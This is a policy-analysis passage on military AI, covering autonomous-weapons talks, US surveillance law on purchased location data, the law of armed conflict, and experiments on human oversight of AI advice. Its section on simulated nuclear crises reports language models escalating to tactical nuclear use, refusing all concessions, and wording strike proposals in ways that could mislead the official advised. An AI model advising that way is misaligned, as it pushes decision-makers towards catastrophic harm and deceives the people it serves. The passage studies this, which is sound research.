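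The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, which means that a proposal fails if a single party objects. That gives Russia and the United States the power to strike out sentences that most other governments want. The rule has a purpose. It keeps the main military powers in the room, and a limit they had all accepted would cover the armies most likely to field these weapons. But it has produced very little. The Guardian's reporting, relayed in РБК-Україна's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, notes that the convention has adopted no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. (A protocol of 2003 deals with clearing unexploded munitions after a war.)

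Every member state has one vote in the UN General Assembly, and decisions need only a majority. The Assembly's resolutions on disarmament aren't binding, but it can start negotiations on a treaty and adopt the result by vote, as it did with the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013 after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked consensus. The treaty then binds the states that join it.

The UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, in which all member states sit, last voted on autonomous weapons on 29 October 2026. It voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution urging states to negotiate rules. The full Assembly does not appear to have voted on that resolution by early December. It adopted the previous year's resolution by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the record of its *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025).

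These totals have hardly changed since the committee's first vote on the subject in 2023, which a United Nations summary gives as 164 to 5, but the resolutions have become more demanding. The first mainly asked for a report on states' views. According to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), the November 2025 resolution called for completing the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". The resolutions have kept the support of about 160 states while asking for more, which is progress of a kind, but the greater demands lost them the support of the United States, which had voted for the first one.

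In October 2026 the United States voted against, along with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus. Earlier that month, the United States had proposed a slower alternative, a five-year process leading to a non-binding instrument.

Russia has opposed these resolutions from the start. It says it supports the convention, and its delegate welcomes the expert group's "meaningful work" in a 2025 United Nations transcript. This is consistent with its votes, because Russia can block any result in the expert group but not in the Assembly.

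China abstained. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations told Excélsior that China is deliberately ambiguous, favouring a binding instrument once "conditions have matured". India, which had voted against the 2023 resolution, was not among the five opponents. It has long argued that the expert group should handle the subject and that a binding treaty would be premature.

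The convention's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that it launch negotiations on a rulebook. The conference ended early on Saturday the 21st with a weaker outcome: the expert group has two more years to "elaborate" an instrument and will recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol.

Nakamitsu called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Beatrice Fihn, who founded the advocacy group Lex International, accused the states of "pushing the can down the road for two more years" (Alabama Public Radio, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

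More than 100 states wanted new law. Diplomats told the Guardian that the Russian delegation had stalled on purpose, while the Americans looked for a statement everybody could accept. Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted a treaty, preferring a non-binding agreement, according to the same report. France had joined 50 countries in October in calling human control over the use of force urgent, so a government can endorse the goal and still resist a treaty.

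Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch pointed out that states have negotiated treaties in 15 months. The consensus rule, which the new mandate keeps, is a bigger obstacle than time because it lets any party block the result in 2028. Campaigners therefore want to move the talks to the General Assembly. They would probably get a stronger text there, but with support from fewer of the large military powers.

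### Commitments that bind nobody

Governments have found it easier to agree on principles. In February 2023 the United States launched a *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. More than 50 states have since endorsed it, but Russia, China and India have not. Endorsing states promise, among other things, to test their systems, train the people who use them, have senior officials oversee high-consequence applications, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration bans nothing, but it covers military AI in general, including targeting support, whereas the Geneva text is about weapons.

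In the same month, the Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits on "responsible AI in the military domain", known as REAIM. About 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed a call to action at the first summit, in The Hague. In Seoul in September 2024, 61 states endorsed a more detailed "blueprint for action", but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final document, and neither the United States nor China was among them. Voluntary principles are supposed to be the easy first step towards firmer rules, so the decline in support is discouraging for advocates of a treaty.

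The most specific understanding between rivals concerns nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. This was a real step for two nuclear powers that agree on little. But the understanding doesn't say what counts as control. A president with six minutes to decide and information only from an AI system would still be the one deciding. The understanding also has no means of verification, and it covers two of the nine nuclear-armed states. According to American officials, Trump and Xi discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons more generally when they met in November 2026, but that does not appear to have led to a commitment.

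Other nuclear powers accept the principle of human control over nuclear weapons more readily than a UN text about it. India told the Assembly's disarmament committee in October 2026 that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). France, Britain and the United States promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of such decisions. But France, Russia, Israel and North Korea voted against Mexico's 2025 resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command. The committee passed it by 115 to 8 with 44 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. The full Assembly later voted 118 to 9 in favour, according to a United Nations summary.

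### The duty to review new weapons

Most countries already have a binding duty to review new weapons, including autonomous ones. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. For the radar-hunting drone, government lawyers would ask whether it can tell military radars from civilian ones where the Air Force plans to use it. If it can do so at sea but not near an airport, they could approve it only for use at sea.

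About 175 states are parties to the protocol, including Russia, China and most of Europe. The United States, India, Israel, Iran and Turkey are not. The United States has still reviewed its new weapons since the 1970s under its own policy. The ICRC argues that all states must do so, whether or not they have joined the protocol, because they can't otherwise know that their weapons are lawful.

The reviews have weaknesses as an international safeguard. Each state judges its own weapons and doesn't have to publish the result, and only a minority of parties are known to have a regular procedure. Lawyers also disagree about whether software that only recommends targets counts as a means of warfare. If it doesn't, a system like Maven needs no review under Article 36. Even a careful review covers only the version tested, and a later software update could change what the weapon attacks.

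The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is binding and covers 27 countries, but it excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Its preamble gives two reasons: national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state under the EU's founding treaties, and international law is the more appropriate framework for regulating AI in the use of lethal force. The second reason is weaker because states have not written the relevant international law. In Geneva, two of the EU's largest members preferred a non-binding agreement.

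### Would a treaty restrain anyone?

A government can support a ban while defining the banned weapon so narrowly that it owns none. In a 2022 paper, China proposed prohibiting weapons that are lethal, fully autonomous, impossible to stop once launched, indiscriminate and able to evolve by themselves. Hardly any commander would want a weapon with all five features, so China would give up nothing under the ban. The 2025 draft by the expert group's Dutch chair used a much broader description. It covered weapons that can identify or select a target and engage it without a human user intervening, including the Harpy and the automatic guns on warships. States that own such weapons can accept this description only if the accompanying rules let them keep some, which is a good argument for regulating most autonomous weapons and banning few.

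The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people is harder to evade through definitions, because it depends on the target and not on how the weapon works. But an army could still program a drone to hunt motorcycles, which Russian soldiers in Ukraine have often ridden in attacks, and say that it only attacks vehicles.

Verification is a bigger problem. Inspectors can count missile silos, but a drone with a camera, a radio and a processor looks the same whether or not its software waits for a person's approval. An army could keep to the rule in peacetime and install different software on the first day of a war. This weakens the argument about mutual restraint in particular, since each side gives up the weapon only because it believes the other has done so.

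Supporters can reply that much of the law of armed conflict has no inspectors. The rule against attacking civilians depends on training, discipline and investigation, and armies that break it still lose some reputation and support. Investigators could examine an autonomous attack similarly if the weapon kept a record of what it detected and who had authorised what. That would help most with armies willing to hand over their records. It would also require traceability, which the September text no longer mentions.

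Because the military powers resist a treaty, supporters argue that one can work without them. States that join are bound whatever Russia does, and a widely accepted rule can affect outsiders too. Allies that fight alongside members have to plan around it, and arms makers that want to sell to members have a reason to build weapons that comply. Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster bombs, stopped making them in 2016, although the United States never joined the treaty that bans them. Falling orders were one of its reasons, so the treaty doesn't fully explain the decision. In the 1990s, after consensus had failed within the convention, states negotiated a separate treaty banning anti-personnel mines. That treaty also changed some outsiders' conduct, though several members on Russia's border have recently left it.

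Those departures bring back the problem that a treaty was meant to solve. If Poland and Finland gave up a weapon that Russia kept, they would be restraining themselves alone against an enemy that didn't. A treaty that only some states join is a small sacrifice for Ireland or Panama, which are unlikely to fight such an enemy. For a state next to Russia, the treaty's value depends on how useful the banned weapons are. Almost any state should be able to accept a ban on unpredictable weapons, since armies have their own reasons to avoid them. A ban on drones that attack soldiers without an operator would be a much greater disadvantage once jamming had made it hard for drones to communicate with their operators.

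Russia and the United States seem to expect a shared standard to cause them some trouble even if they never sign up to it. Even a binding protocol under the convention would apply only to states that chose to accept it, so both governments could have let the September text through and ignored it. Instead, they spent 15 hours taking sentences out, though some of that may be ordinary diplomatic caution.

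## Whether existing law already sets enough limits

One of the department's replies to proposals for new limits, whether from Congress, from Anthropic or in Geneva, is that the law already sets them. According to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, a post Michael holds, saw no need for further restrictions because law and department policy already bar mass surveillance of Americans. An "any lawful use" clause leaves no other limit in place, so a supplier that signs one gives up very little if he is right but a great deal if he is wrong.

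Judge Lin declined to say who is right, writing that disputes about surveillance, lethal weapons and the extent of lawful use were "not for this Court to answer in this litigation". Huddleston (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, quotes her with approval in *The AI Policy Questions in the Underlying Issues of the Anthropic-Pentagon Case* and thinks Congress should settle these disputes. For now, the legal limits depend heavily on the use. Tapping Americans' phones without a court order is generally a crime, but the department already buys records of where those phones have been and considers this lawful.

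### The rules on watching Americans

The Fourth Amendment to the US constitution forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures", so police looking for evidence of a crime usually need a warrant, which a judge grants only if there is probable cause. But in two 1970s cases the Supreme Court held that people can't reasonably expect privacy in records they have given to a bank or a telephone company. Under this "third-party doctrine", the government could get such records without a warrant.

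The U.S. Supreme Court made an exception for phone location in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police had obtained seven days of records showing which phone masts a robbery suspect's phone had connected to. The Court called this a search, although a phone company held the records, because a phone goes nearly everywhere its owner goes and the records let police trace anybody's past movements. In June 2026, the Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States*. Police investigating a bank robbery had made Google hand over the locations of phones near the scene, and six of the nine justices held that obtaining even two hours of such data is a search. The majority noted that two hours of data can show who attended a political rally.

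The main statute for intelligence work is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978. To wiretap an American inside the country, an agency needs an order from a special court, which must find probable cause that the target is an agent of a foreign power. An AI system that listened to every American's calls would plainly break this law, so Michael's position is strongest here.

FISA is looser when the target is a foreigner abroad. Section 702 of the act, which came up for renewal in 2026, allows agencies to collect such targets' communications without individual court orders, including messages from Americans who write to them. Agencies search this material for Americans' information thousands of times a year, according to official statistics, so an article from CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, seems to be wrong in saying that they don't analyse the Americans' side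 of it. Anthropic has reportedly not objected to the use of Claude on data collected under FISA, so it defines mass domestic surveillance more narrowly than many of its supporters do.

Much of what FISA leaves out falls under Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981. It lets intelligence agencies collect information about "US persons" (mainly citizens and permanent residents) only under procedures that the attorney general has approved. Under the department's 2016 manual of procedures, a component may deliberately collect "publicly available" information about Americans, which includes anything the public can buy, if it reasonably believes that its work requires the information. The manual also forbids collecting information about Americans *solely* to monitor activity that the First Amendment protects, such as speech and protest. A president can rewrite the order, and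 the department can rewrite the manual with the attorney general's approval.

The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the armed forces to execute the law unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. This is why soldiers don't normally arrest people or search houses. But the act was written for troops in the street and doesn't mention information.

### The gap for purchased data

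The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally requires the government to get a warrant, court order or subpoena before it obtains customer records from phone companies and online services. Because a data broker is neither, a weather app can sell its users' locations to a broker, and the broker can sell them to the department. Amodei complained about this gap. It is also the subject of *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), which carried a brief supporting Anthropic from two civil liberties groups, the ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology.

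The department admits that it buys commercial data but hasn't revealed how much. Just Security cites earlier press reports that US Special Operations Command bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads, and that the Defense Intelligence Agency received phone locations from inside the United States. In the Bloomberg report *Pentagon feud with Anthropic shines light on AI's role in mass surveillance*, Bang and Gallagher call such purchases "lightly regulated".

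Government lawyers argue that *Carpenter* doesn't apply, mainly because the case concerned records the government had compelled a company to produce, whereas a broker sells data willingly. The Defense Intelligence Agency has called *Carpenter* a "narrow" decision, and the office that oversees the intelligence agencies has suggested that intelligence collection may be a "special need" outside the normal warrant rule. Another argument is that it would be strange if only the US military had to ask a judge, when an advertiser, a hedge fund or a foreign spy using a front company can buy the same data. Critics reply that the government, unlike a hedge fund, can put people on a watchlist.

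*Chatrie* didn't decide the point, and its wording helps both sides. The majority says that police intrude on privacy "when they demand the information", which helps the government because buying data isn't demanding it. But the opinion also rejects the idea that people, merely by using their phones normally, share with companies data "which then can be freely passed on to the government". Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, think this lays the foundation for closing the gap. They argue that if people keep their privacy rights in data that a company holds, it makes little sense for those rights to vanish because the government paid. Laperruque also signed the brief for Anthropic, so the two sources aren't independent, but the argument is good. At the least, *Chatrie* makes it hard to say that the data deserve no protection, and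 leaves the government relying mostly on the fact that it bought them.

### A million phones

Suppose an intelligence component of the department buys three months of location records for a million phones in and around Chicago. Each record contains an advertising ID, a position and a time, but no name.

No statute clearly forbids the purchase. The department's manual permits it if the component reasonably believes it needs the data for an authorised purpose. Whether the Fourth Amendment permits it is unsettled. Immigration and Customs Enforcement has argued that an advertising ID, unlike a phone number, raises no constitutional problem. That argument looks weak after *Chatrie*, because the Court found a search even though the first batches of data from Google also had no names. Even if a court called the purchase a search, the department could argue that it was reasonable, since the constitution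 bans only unreasonable searches.

Once the data arrive, the manual's rules on storage apply. According to a summary published by U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, information counts as "collected" when a component receives it, so the rules cover even files nobody has opened. The component generally has up to five years to decide whether information about Americans meets the standard for keeping it permanently, and must delete what doesn't. A 2024 framework for the intelligence agencies adds safeguards for "sensitive" commercial data, such as restricted access and written justification. But each agency decides whether a dataset contains a "substantial" volume of Americans' information, and which safeguards to apply.

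These internal rules can work. In January 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it kept American location data separate, and that staff had received permission to search it only five times in two and a half years. That is fairly strict, but the agency adopted this practice voluntarily and could change it. The practice also dates from before analysts could query the whole collection in plain English.

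The component now asks a model who attended a protest one Saturday. The software identifies the phones that were in the square that afternoon, tracks each one to where it is kept overnight, and matches the address to a name. Older software could do much of this. A language model can also read social media posts and other unstructured text, and infer a person's politics even when the text never states them.

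The manual and the Privacy Act of 1974 both forbid this if the component has no purpose beyond watching protesters. The act bars federal agencies from keeping records of how citizens and permanent residents exercise their First Amendment rights, unless a statute or the person concerned authorises it or the record falls within an authorised law enforcement activity. This is a real limit that the critics sometimes overlook.

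The manual's ban may not apply if the department suspects that a foreign group helped to organise the march, because it would then no longer be collecting *solely* to monitor protest. Just Security notes that the Trump administration has designated alleged antifa affiliates in Europe and Palestinian non-profits as terrorist groups, so an American organisation slightly connected to one of them could become a subject of foreign intelligence. The law enforcement exception in the Privacy Act could also cover an investigation of violence at the march.

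Courts have not settled whether the model's inference is itself a search. They have mostly treated the acquisition of data as the search and left the government free to study what it lawfully holds. On that view, the constitution places no further limits at the stage where AI makes the most difference. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result in *Chatrie* but not the reasoning, offers a possible basis for such limits. He would treat the location records as the phone user's own property, and he defines a search as looking through something in order to find something. Combing through the million phones would seem to fit that definition. But no other justice joined his opinion, and the terms of many apps give the company a right to sell the data.

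None of these rules sets a minimum accuracy for the model. If ten thousand of the million phones were at the march, and the model flags all of them but also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest, about half of the names on its list will be wrong.

Finally, the component gives the list to the Department of Homeland Security. The Posse Comitatus Act would stop soldiers from arresting the people on it, but passing on information doesn't normally violate the Act, because courts usually look for direct and active military involvement. Another statute expressly allows the military to give civilian police information collected in the normal course of its operations. A list Homeland Security had ordered would fit that description poorly, and it is unsettled whether preparing one amounts to executing the law. The manual lets components share information about Americans with a federal agency if they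 reasonably believe the agency needs it for its lawful work.

The law bars Homeland Security from punishing people for attending a lawful protest, but someone who is searched more often at airports will struggle to prove that a protest was the reason. The agency also might not need the military's data. Criminal Legal News' *Surveillance for Sale* describes records obtained by the ACLU showing that Customs and Border Protection, part of Homeland Security, had bought hundreds of thousands of location points from a single broker, a small fraction of what was available to it.

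The law forbids the military from compiling a list of protesters because they are protesters, but it permits most of the steps towards that list if an official can name another purpose. OpenAI's amended contract appears to forbid both the list and those steps, because it bars deliberately tracking Americans through purchased data. But Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* quotes the clause as opening with "Consistent with applicable laws", and the department could argue that the clause only restates those laws.

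Congress didn't deal with this long ago partly because surveillance used to be expensive. CEPA gives the example of a National Security Agency linguist who understands all 22 dialects of Arabic. Her time is so scarce that the agency reserves it for the most important targets. With a model that understands every dialect, the agency no longer has to choose. *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* rest on much the same observation, that people could once count on the police being unable to follow everybody. The justices have applied it to collecting data, but neither they nor Congress has applied it to reading that data.

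### What the law of armed conflict asks of an attacker

The gap is different for the use of force. The law of armed conflict covers every attack with an autonomous weapon, but it has no rules specific to autonomy. Distinction, proportionality and precaution require a commander planning to launch the radar-hunting drone to verify, as far as is feasible, that radars of the chosen type in the chosen area are military, and not to launch if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. Where feasible, she must also choose the time or weapon that spares more civilians. If it becomes apparent after launch that the target is civilian, she must cancel or suspend the attack.

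None of these duties expressly bans a weapon that selects its own target. Treaties usually ban weapons by type, such as poison gas, blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines, and none names autonomous weapons. A weapon that no treaty names is unlawful in itself mainly if nobody can direct it at a specific military objective or limit its effects, or if it causes unnecessary suffering. A drone that reliably recognises one military radar signal passes that test. Some campaigners appeal to the Martens clause, a treaty passage that keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no specific rule applies. Most lawyers treat the clause as a guide to reading other rules and doubt that it can ban a weapon on its own.

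The department concludes that the existing rules are enough. According to its law-of-war manual, duties such as distinction and proportionality fall on people, not machines, so a commander must be able to comply with them while using the machine. If she can't foresee what a drone will hit, launching it is already unlawful, and a new rule would add nothing. This argument is stronger than its critics often allow, because under it existing law already prohibits the crudest kind of killer robot, one released into a city to find its own enemies.

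Critics answer that the rules presuppose a human who judges at the right time. There is no formula for "excessive". It requires comparing lives with military advantage, and the result depends on circumstances that change. The critics' best evidence in the text is the duty to cancel, because a fact has to become apparent to somebody. For example, the commander might launch the drone at ten o'clock, when the radar stands in an empty field. At twenty to eleven, a column of refugees might stop beside it to rest. The drone would still strike at eleven, as designed, because with nobody watching, the refugees' presence would not have become apparent to anyone.

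The department can reply that a gunner can't recall a shell either. But the gunner's estimate is only about a minute old when the shell lands, while the commander's is an hour old and could be a day old with a longer-lasting drone. The law sets no limit on how old an estimate may be. I think the two sides really disagree about this, since nearly everyone accepts that a commander must make the judgment and that some delay is lawful.

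A supplier that accepts an "any lawful use" clause therefore gives up limits on weapons that the law doesn't impose. Anthropic wanted a person involved in every lethal attack, and the law of armed conflict doesn't require that. The law also does little about honest mistakes. War crimes generally require intent or something close to it, so if the drone kills the refugees by mistake, the United States may be responsible as a state without any individual having committed a crime.

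Targeting support raises the same difficulty, though less obviously, because the law doesn't specify how much judgment an officer may delegate to software. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, cites reports that the Pentagon has used AI in Iran to recommend hundreds of targets, rank them and "even evaluate whether the targeting is legal". A commander may take advice from software, just as she may from a lawyer. But if the same program proposes a target and clears it as legal, the only independent judgment left is the commander's own.

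### What binds in nuclear command

The limits on automation in nuclear command come almost entirely from policy. The president alone can order a launch, based on his position as commander in chief and on long practice. Defense Department rules require two people to act together at critical steps. In its 2022 nuclear posture review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for every action critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Section 1638 of the 2025 defence authorization act supports the same idea, but only as a statement of policy, and no statute makes it an offence to automate a launch.

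The Biden administration's 2024 framework on AI in national security turned the nuclear promise into a prohibition for agencies. It also barred the use of AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights. Trump's June memorandum rescinded that framework. Its replacement text requires national security uses of AI to respect civil liberties and the law, and calls for a new framework by September. The change shows how quickly a president can remove a rule that exists only as policy. It is not evidence that anyone plans to automate a nuclear launch, and no president has an obvious reason to give up that decision.

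### Two readings of "lawful"

In the department's best reading, "lawful" covers the constitution, statutes, treaties the country has joined and binding orders, and its meaning changes as the law does. When the Supreme Court decided *Chatrie*, the range of lawful uses immediately shrank for every model under such a clause, without contract renegotiation. If Congress banned the purchase of location data, the clause would exclude that too. A supplier's list of forbidden uses doesn't adjust automatically, and it gives a company's lawyers a say over questions that courts and legislators are meant to answer.

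The critics' strongest argument is that "lawful" means whatever the department's lawyers conclude, often in secret and sometimes under rules the department wrote. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a blog post that draws on readers' research into national security law, stresses that the department can change many of the relevant rules, including Directive 3000.09, whenever it likes. The ACLU and CDT add that government lawyers have stretched ordinary words before, such as when they secretly interpreted a power to obtain "relevant" records to include records of nearly every American phone call.

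International law adds another ambiguity. In *AI and the Dangerous Fiction of All Lawful Use*, Allison-Hope and Levine (2026) warn that the clause risks widespread violations of human rights law and the law of armed conflict. Read literally, a clause limited to lawful uses can't authorise a violation of either, so their worry makes more sense as one about whose interpretation of the law counts. The United States, for example, has long held that the main treaty on civil and political rights doesn't bind it outside its own territory, and many other governments disagree.

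Both readings are partly right, but the critics' is stronger when the use is secret. Within the executive branch, the department's general counsel normally decides what is lawful, and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel can settle disputes with an opinion it need not publish. The FISA court reviews only what FISA covers, which in the government's view excludes data purchases. People who suspect that the department is watching them have trouble getting an ordinary court to hear their case. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court rejected a suit by political activists over the Army's files on civilians because they couldn't point to a specific harm. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), it rejected a suit by lawyers and journalists who couldn't prove that the government had intercepted their communications.

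Secrecy is a reason for someone outside the department to check its reading of the law, but it does little to justify giving that job to the supplier, who can't see what happens on a classified network either.

### What would settle the question

A court ruling on purchased data would do most to settle the dispute over surveillance. It would probably come from a criminal case in which a defendant learned that the investigation had begun with a purchase and asked the judge to exclude the evidence. Such cases can take years. The police sought the warrant in *Chatrie* in June 2019, and seven years later the Supreme Court sent the case back to a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid. A ruling about police might also leave the military free to argue a "special need", and intelligence work seldom leads to a trial where anyone could challenge that argument.

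The government could publish a legal opinion much sooner. The positions that ACLU and CDT cite all predate *Chatrie*. If the department briefly stated whether it still believes it can buy Americans' location data without a warrant, and how it may then use a model on that data, suppliers would know what they are signing. The opinion wouldn't bind a court or a later administration. But if Michael is right that the law already forbids mass surveillance, the department would lose little by explaining which law does so and how it applies to the million phones.

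A statute would be the surest remedy. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would require a warrant for such purchases, passed the House in 2024 but never got a vote in the Senate. Laperruque and Ringrose think the courts are unlikely to resolve the issue soon and that going through Congress would be faster.

Courts are less likely to settle the question of autonomous weapons, because hardly anyone could bring a case. A published legal review of one actual weapon would help more than another general statement about human judgment. Reviewers could specify, for example, how long a radar-hunting drone may search before the commander's estimate is too old to rely on.

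## Whether human control works in practice

The legal duties to verify a target and to call off an attack fall on people, so they protect civilians only as well as those people carry them out. Hegseth's officials, Anthropic and nearly everyone in Congress who has drafted a bill rely on a human to give approval or at least supervise. Psychologists have studied two ways that human can fail. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject good advice because it came from a machine.

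### Experiments on people who take advice from AI

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a survey experiment on about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. (Horowitz is the former official who ran the 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09.) Participants judged whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own country or to an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten more pictures in which part of the aircraft was hidden, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, after the participant answered, a "team member" recommended an answer, and the participant could switch to it. The instructions described this team member as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either thoroughly tested or still in testing. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

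In a study by Horowitz and Kahn, participants switched their answers 23 per cent of the time. With other factors held constant, people who knew least about AI switched after its advice in about 20 per cent of rounds, compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate background in AI and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the moderate group's higher rate to overconfidence among people who know a little about a subject.

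Switching wasn't necessarily a mistake, because half of the advice was right. Participants also had good reason to take advice, since they averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, barely better than guessing. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what makes people defer to a machine than of how often a trained analyst would do so wrongly.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) reports the same experiment with people closer to those who would use such systems: 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, tested in May 2025. It compares them with 702 participants from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where the visible features were enough to identify the aircraft, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9 per cent of the time and civilians 9.0 per cent.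 Those figures include rounds in which the advice was right and so couldn't mislead anyone. For rounds with wrong advice, the estimates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians, after adjustment for differences such as age and skill.

This is encouraging for people who trust military training, but the cadets still followed about one wrong recommendation in twelve, even though they weren't under fire or tired from a long shift. Training also may not explain the whole gap between cadets and civilians. The cadets took the survey three years after the civilians, when AI had become much more familiar, and fewer than half of the cadets invited took part.

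Kahn and colleagues probably overstate how often both groups rejected correct advice. They report a rate of about 45 per cent of rounds, which would make algorithm aversion a much bigger problem than automation bias, but they counted people as following advice only if they switched to it. Their total of 516 rounds for the cadets is about what one would expect if they had included every easier round with AI advice. A cadet who had already identified the aircraft correctly had no reason to switch, so much of this "rejection" was probably agreement. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

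The experiment may also understate automation bias, because its AI was wrong half the time and the military would presumably field a much more accurate one. An analyst who has just seen 200 good recommendations has little reason to study the next one closely. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more automation bias errors when a machine is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.

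Higher-ranking officers say they are wary of military AI. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. They rated their trust in fictional military AI systems whose features he varied at random. On a scale from 0 to 1, trust averaged 0.59 for fully autonomous systems and 0.68 for systems that shared control with a person. Civilian deaths had a larger effect, lowering trust by 0.31 at the highest level compared with the lowest. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." But Lushenko measured attitudes, and an officer who distrusts software in general may still approve its suggestions without checking them after reviewing many in a day.

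There is less evidence about AI advice in wartime than about AI advice in general. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people AI advice on 30 decision problems from economics and the social sciences. On average, the advice moved people away from their first leanings, despite the common worry that chatbots tell users what they want to hear. The effect was smaller when the researchers made the AI more flattering. A commander might similarly get useful disagreement from a model. But the result also means that a model's advice changes decisions, which is dangerous when the advice is bad.

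People can be persuaded by an AI's advice even when they have no other reason to believe it. In an experiment described in *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), participants had to pick a terrorist out of a group. Almost nobody chose person C unprompted, but 35 per cent did after hearing that an AI had. In one of the experiments in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers took it away. That task was not military, but the result raises the concern that reviewers who work with targeting software for months could pick up its mistakes and no longer provide an independent check.

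### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Leaders may also ask a model for advice on decisions much larger than whether to hit one building. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Their 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

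Claude used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the simulation sometimes replaced a player's choice with a more extreme one to represent an accident. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

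GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline, but in only 17 per cent of games without one. Officials who had tested it only without deadlines would have thought it cautious. Its wording could also mislead the person it was advising. Before one deadline, its proposal for several nuclear strikes included the phrase "strictly limited to military targets", which might lead a tired official to take the strikes for the moderate option.

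These results can't show how likely a war would be if a government consulted such a model. The models played the leaders, whereas a government would more plausibly use one as an adviser that a person could ignore. No humans played the same game, so nobody knows whether people would have shown more restraint when the deaths were simulated and one side had to win. Payne cites an earlier study by Max Lamparth and colleagues, though, in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Payne's sample is also small, and GPT-5.2's 17 per cent seems to represent a single game. Still, the simulation gives governments a good reason to test how any model they consult behaves when it is losing or facing a short deadline.

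### What happened in the field

The best-documented failures of human supervision involve older and simpler software. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. ARI recounts both cases in a 2026 paper, drawing on work by John Hawley, who studied the Patriot system for the US Army. The crew that shot down the Tornado had less than ten seconds to decide. The Army then told crews to keep their launchers on standby, so that firing would require a deliberate step. In the F/A-18 case, an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready, apparently only as a preparation, and the system fired automatically.

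Both accidents deserve considerable weight as evidence because investigators could reconstruct what people and machines did. A person was formally in control each time, and the second accident happened despite a safeguard meant to strengthen that control. But air-defence crews have only seconds to decide, so their experience is less relevant to analysts who have hours to choose a building as a target.

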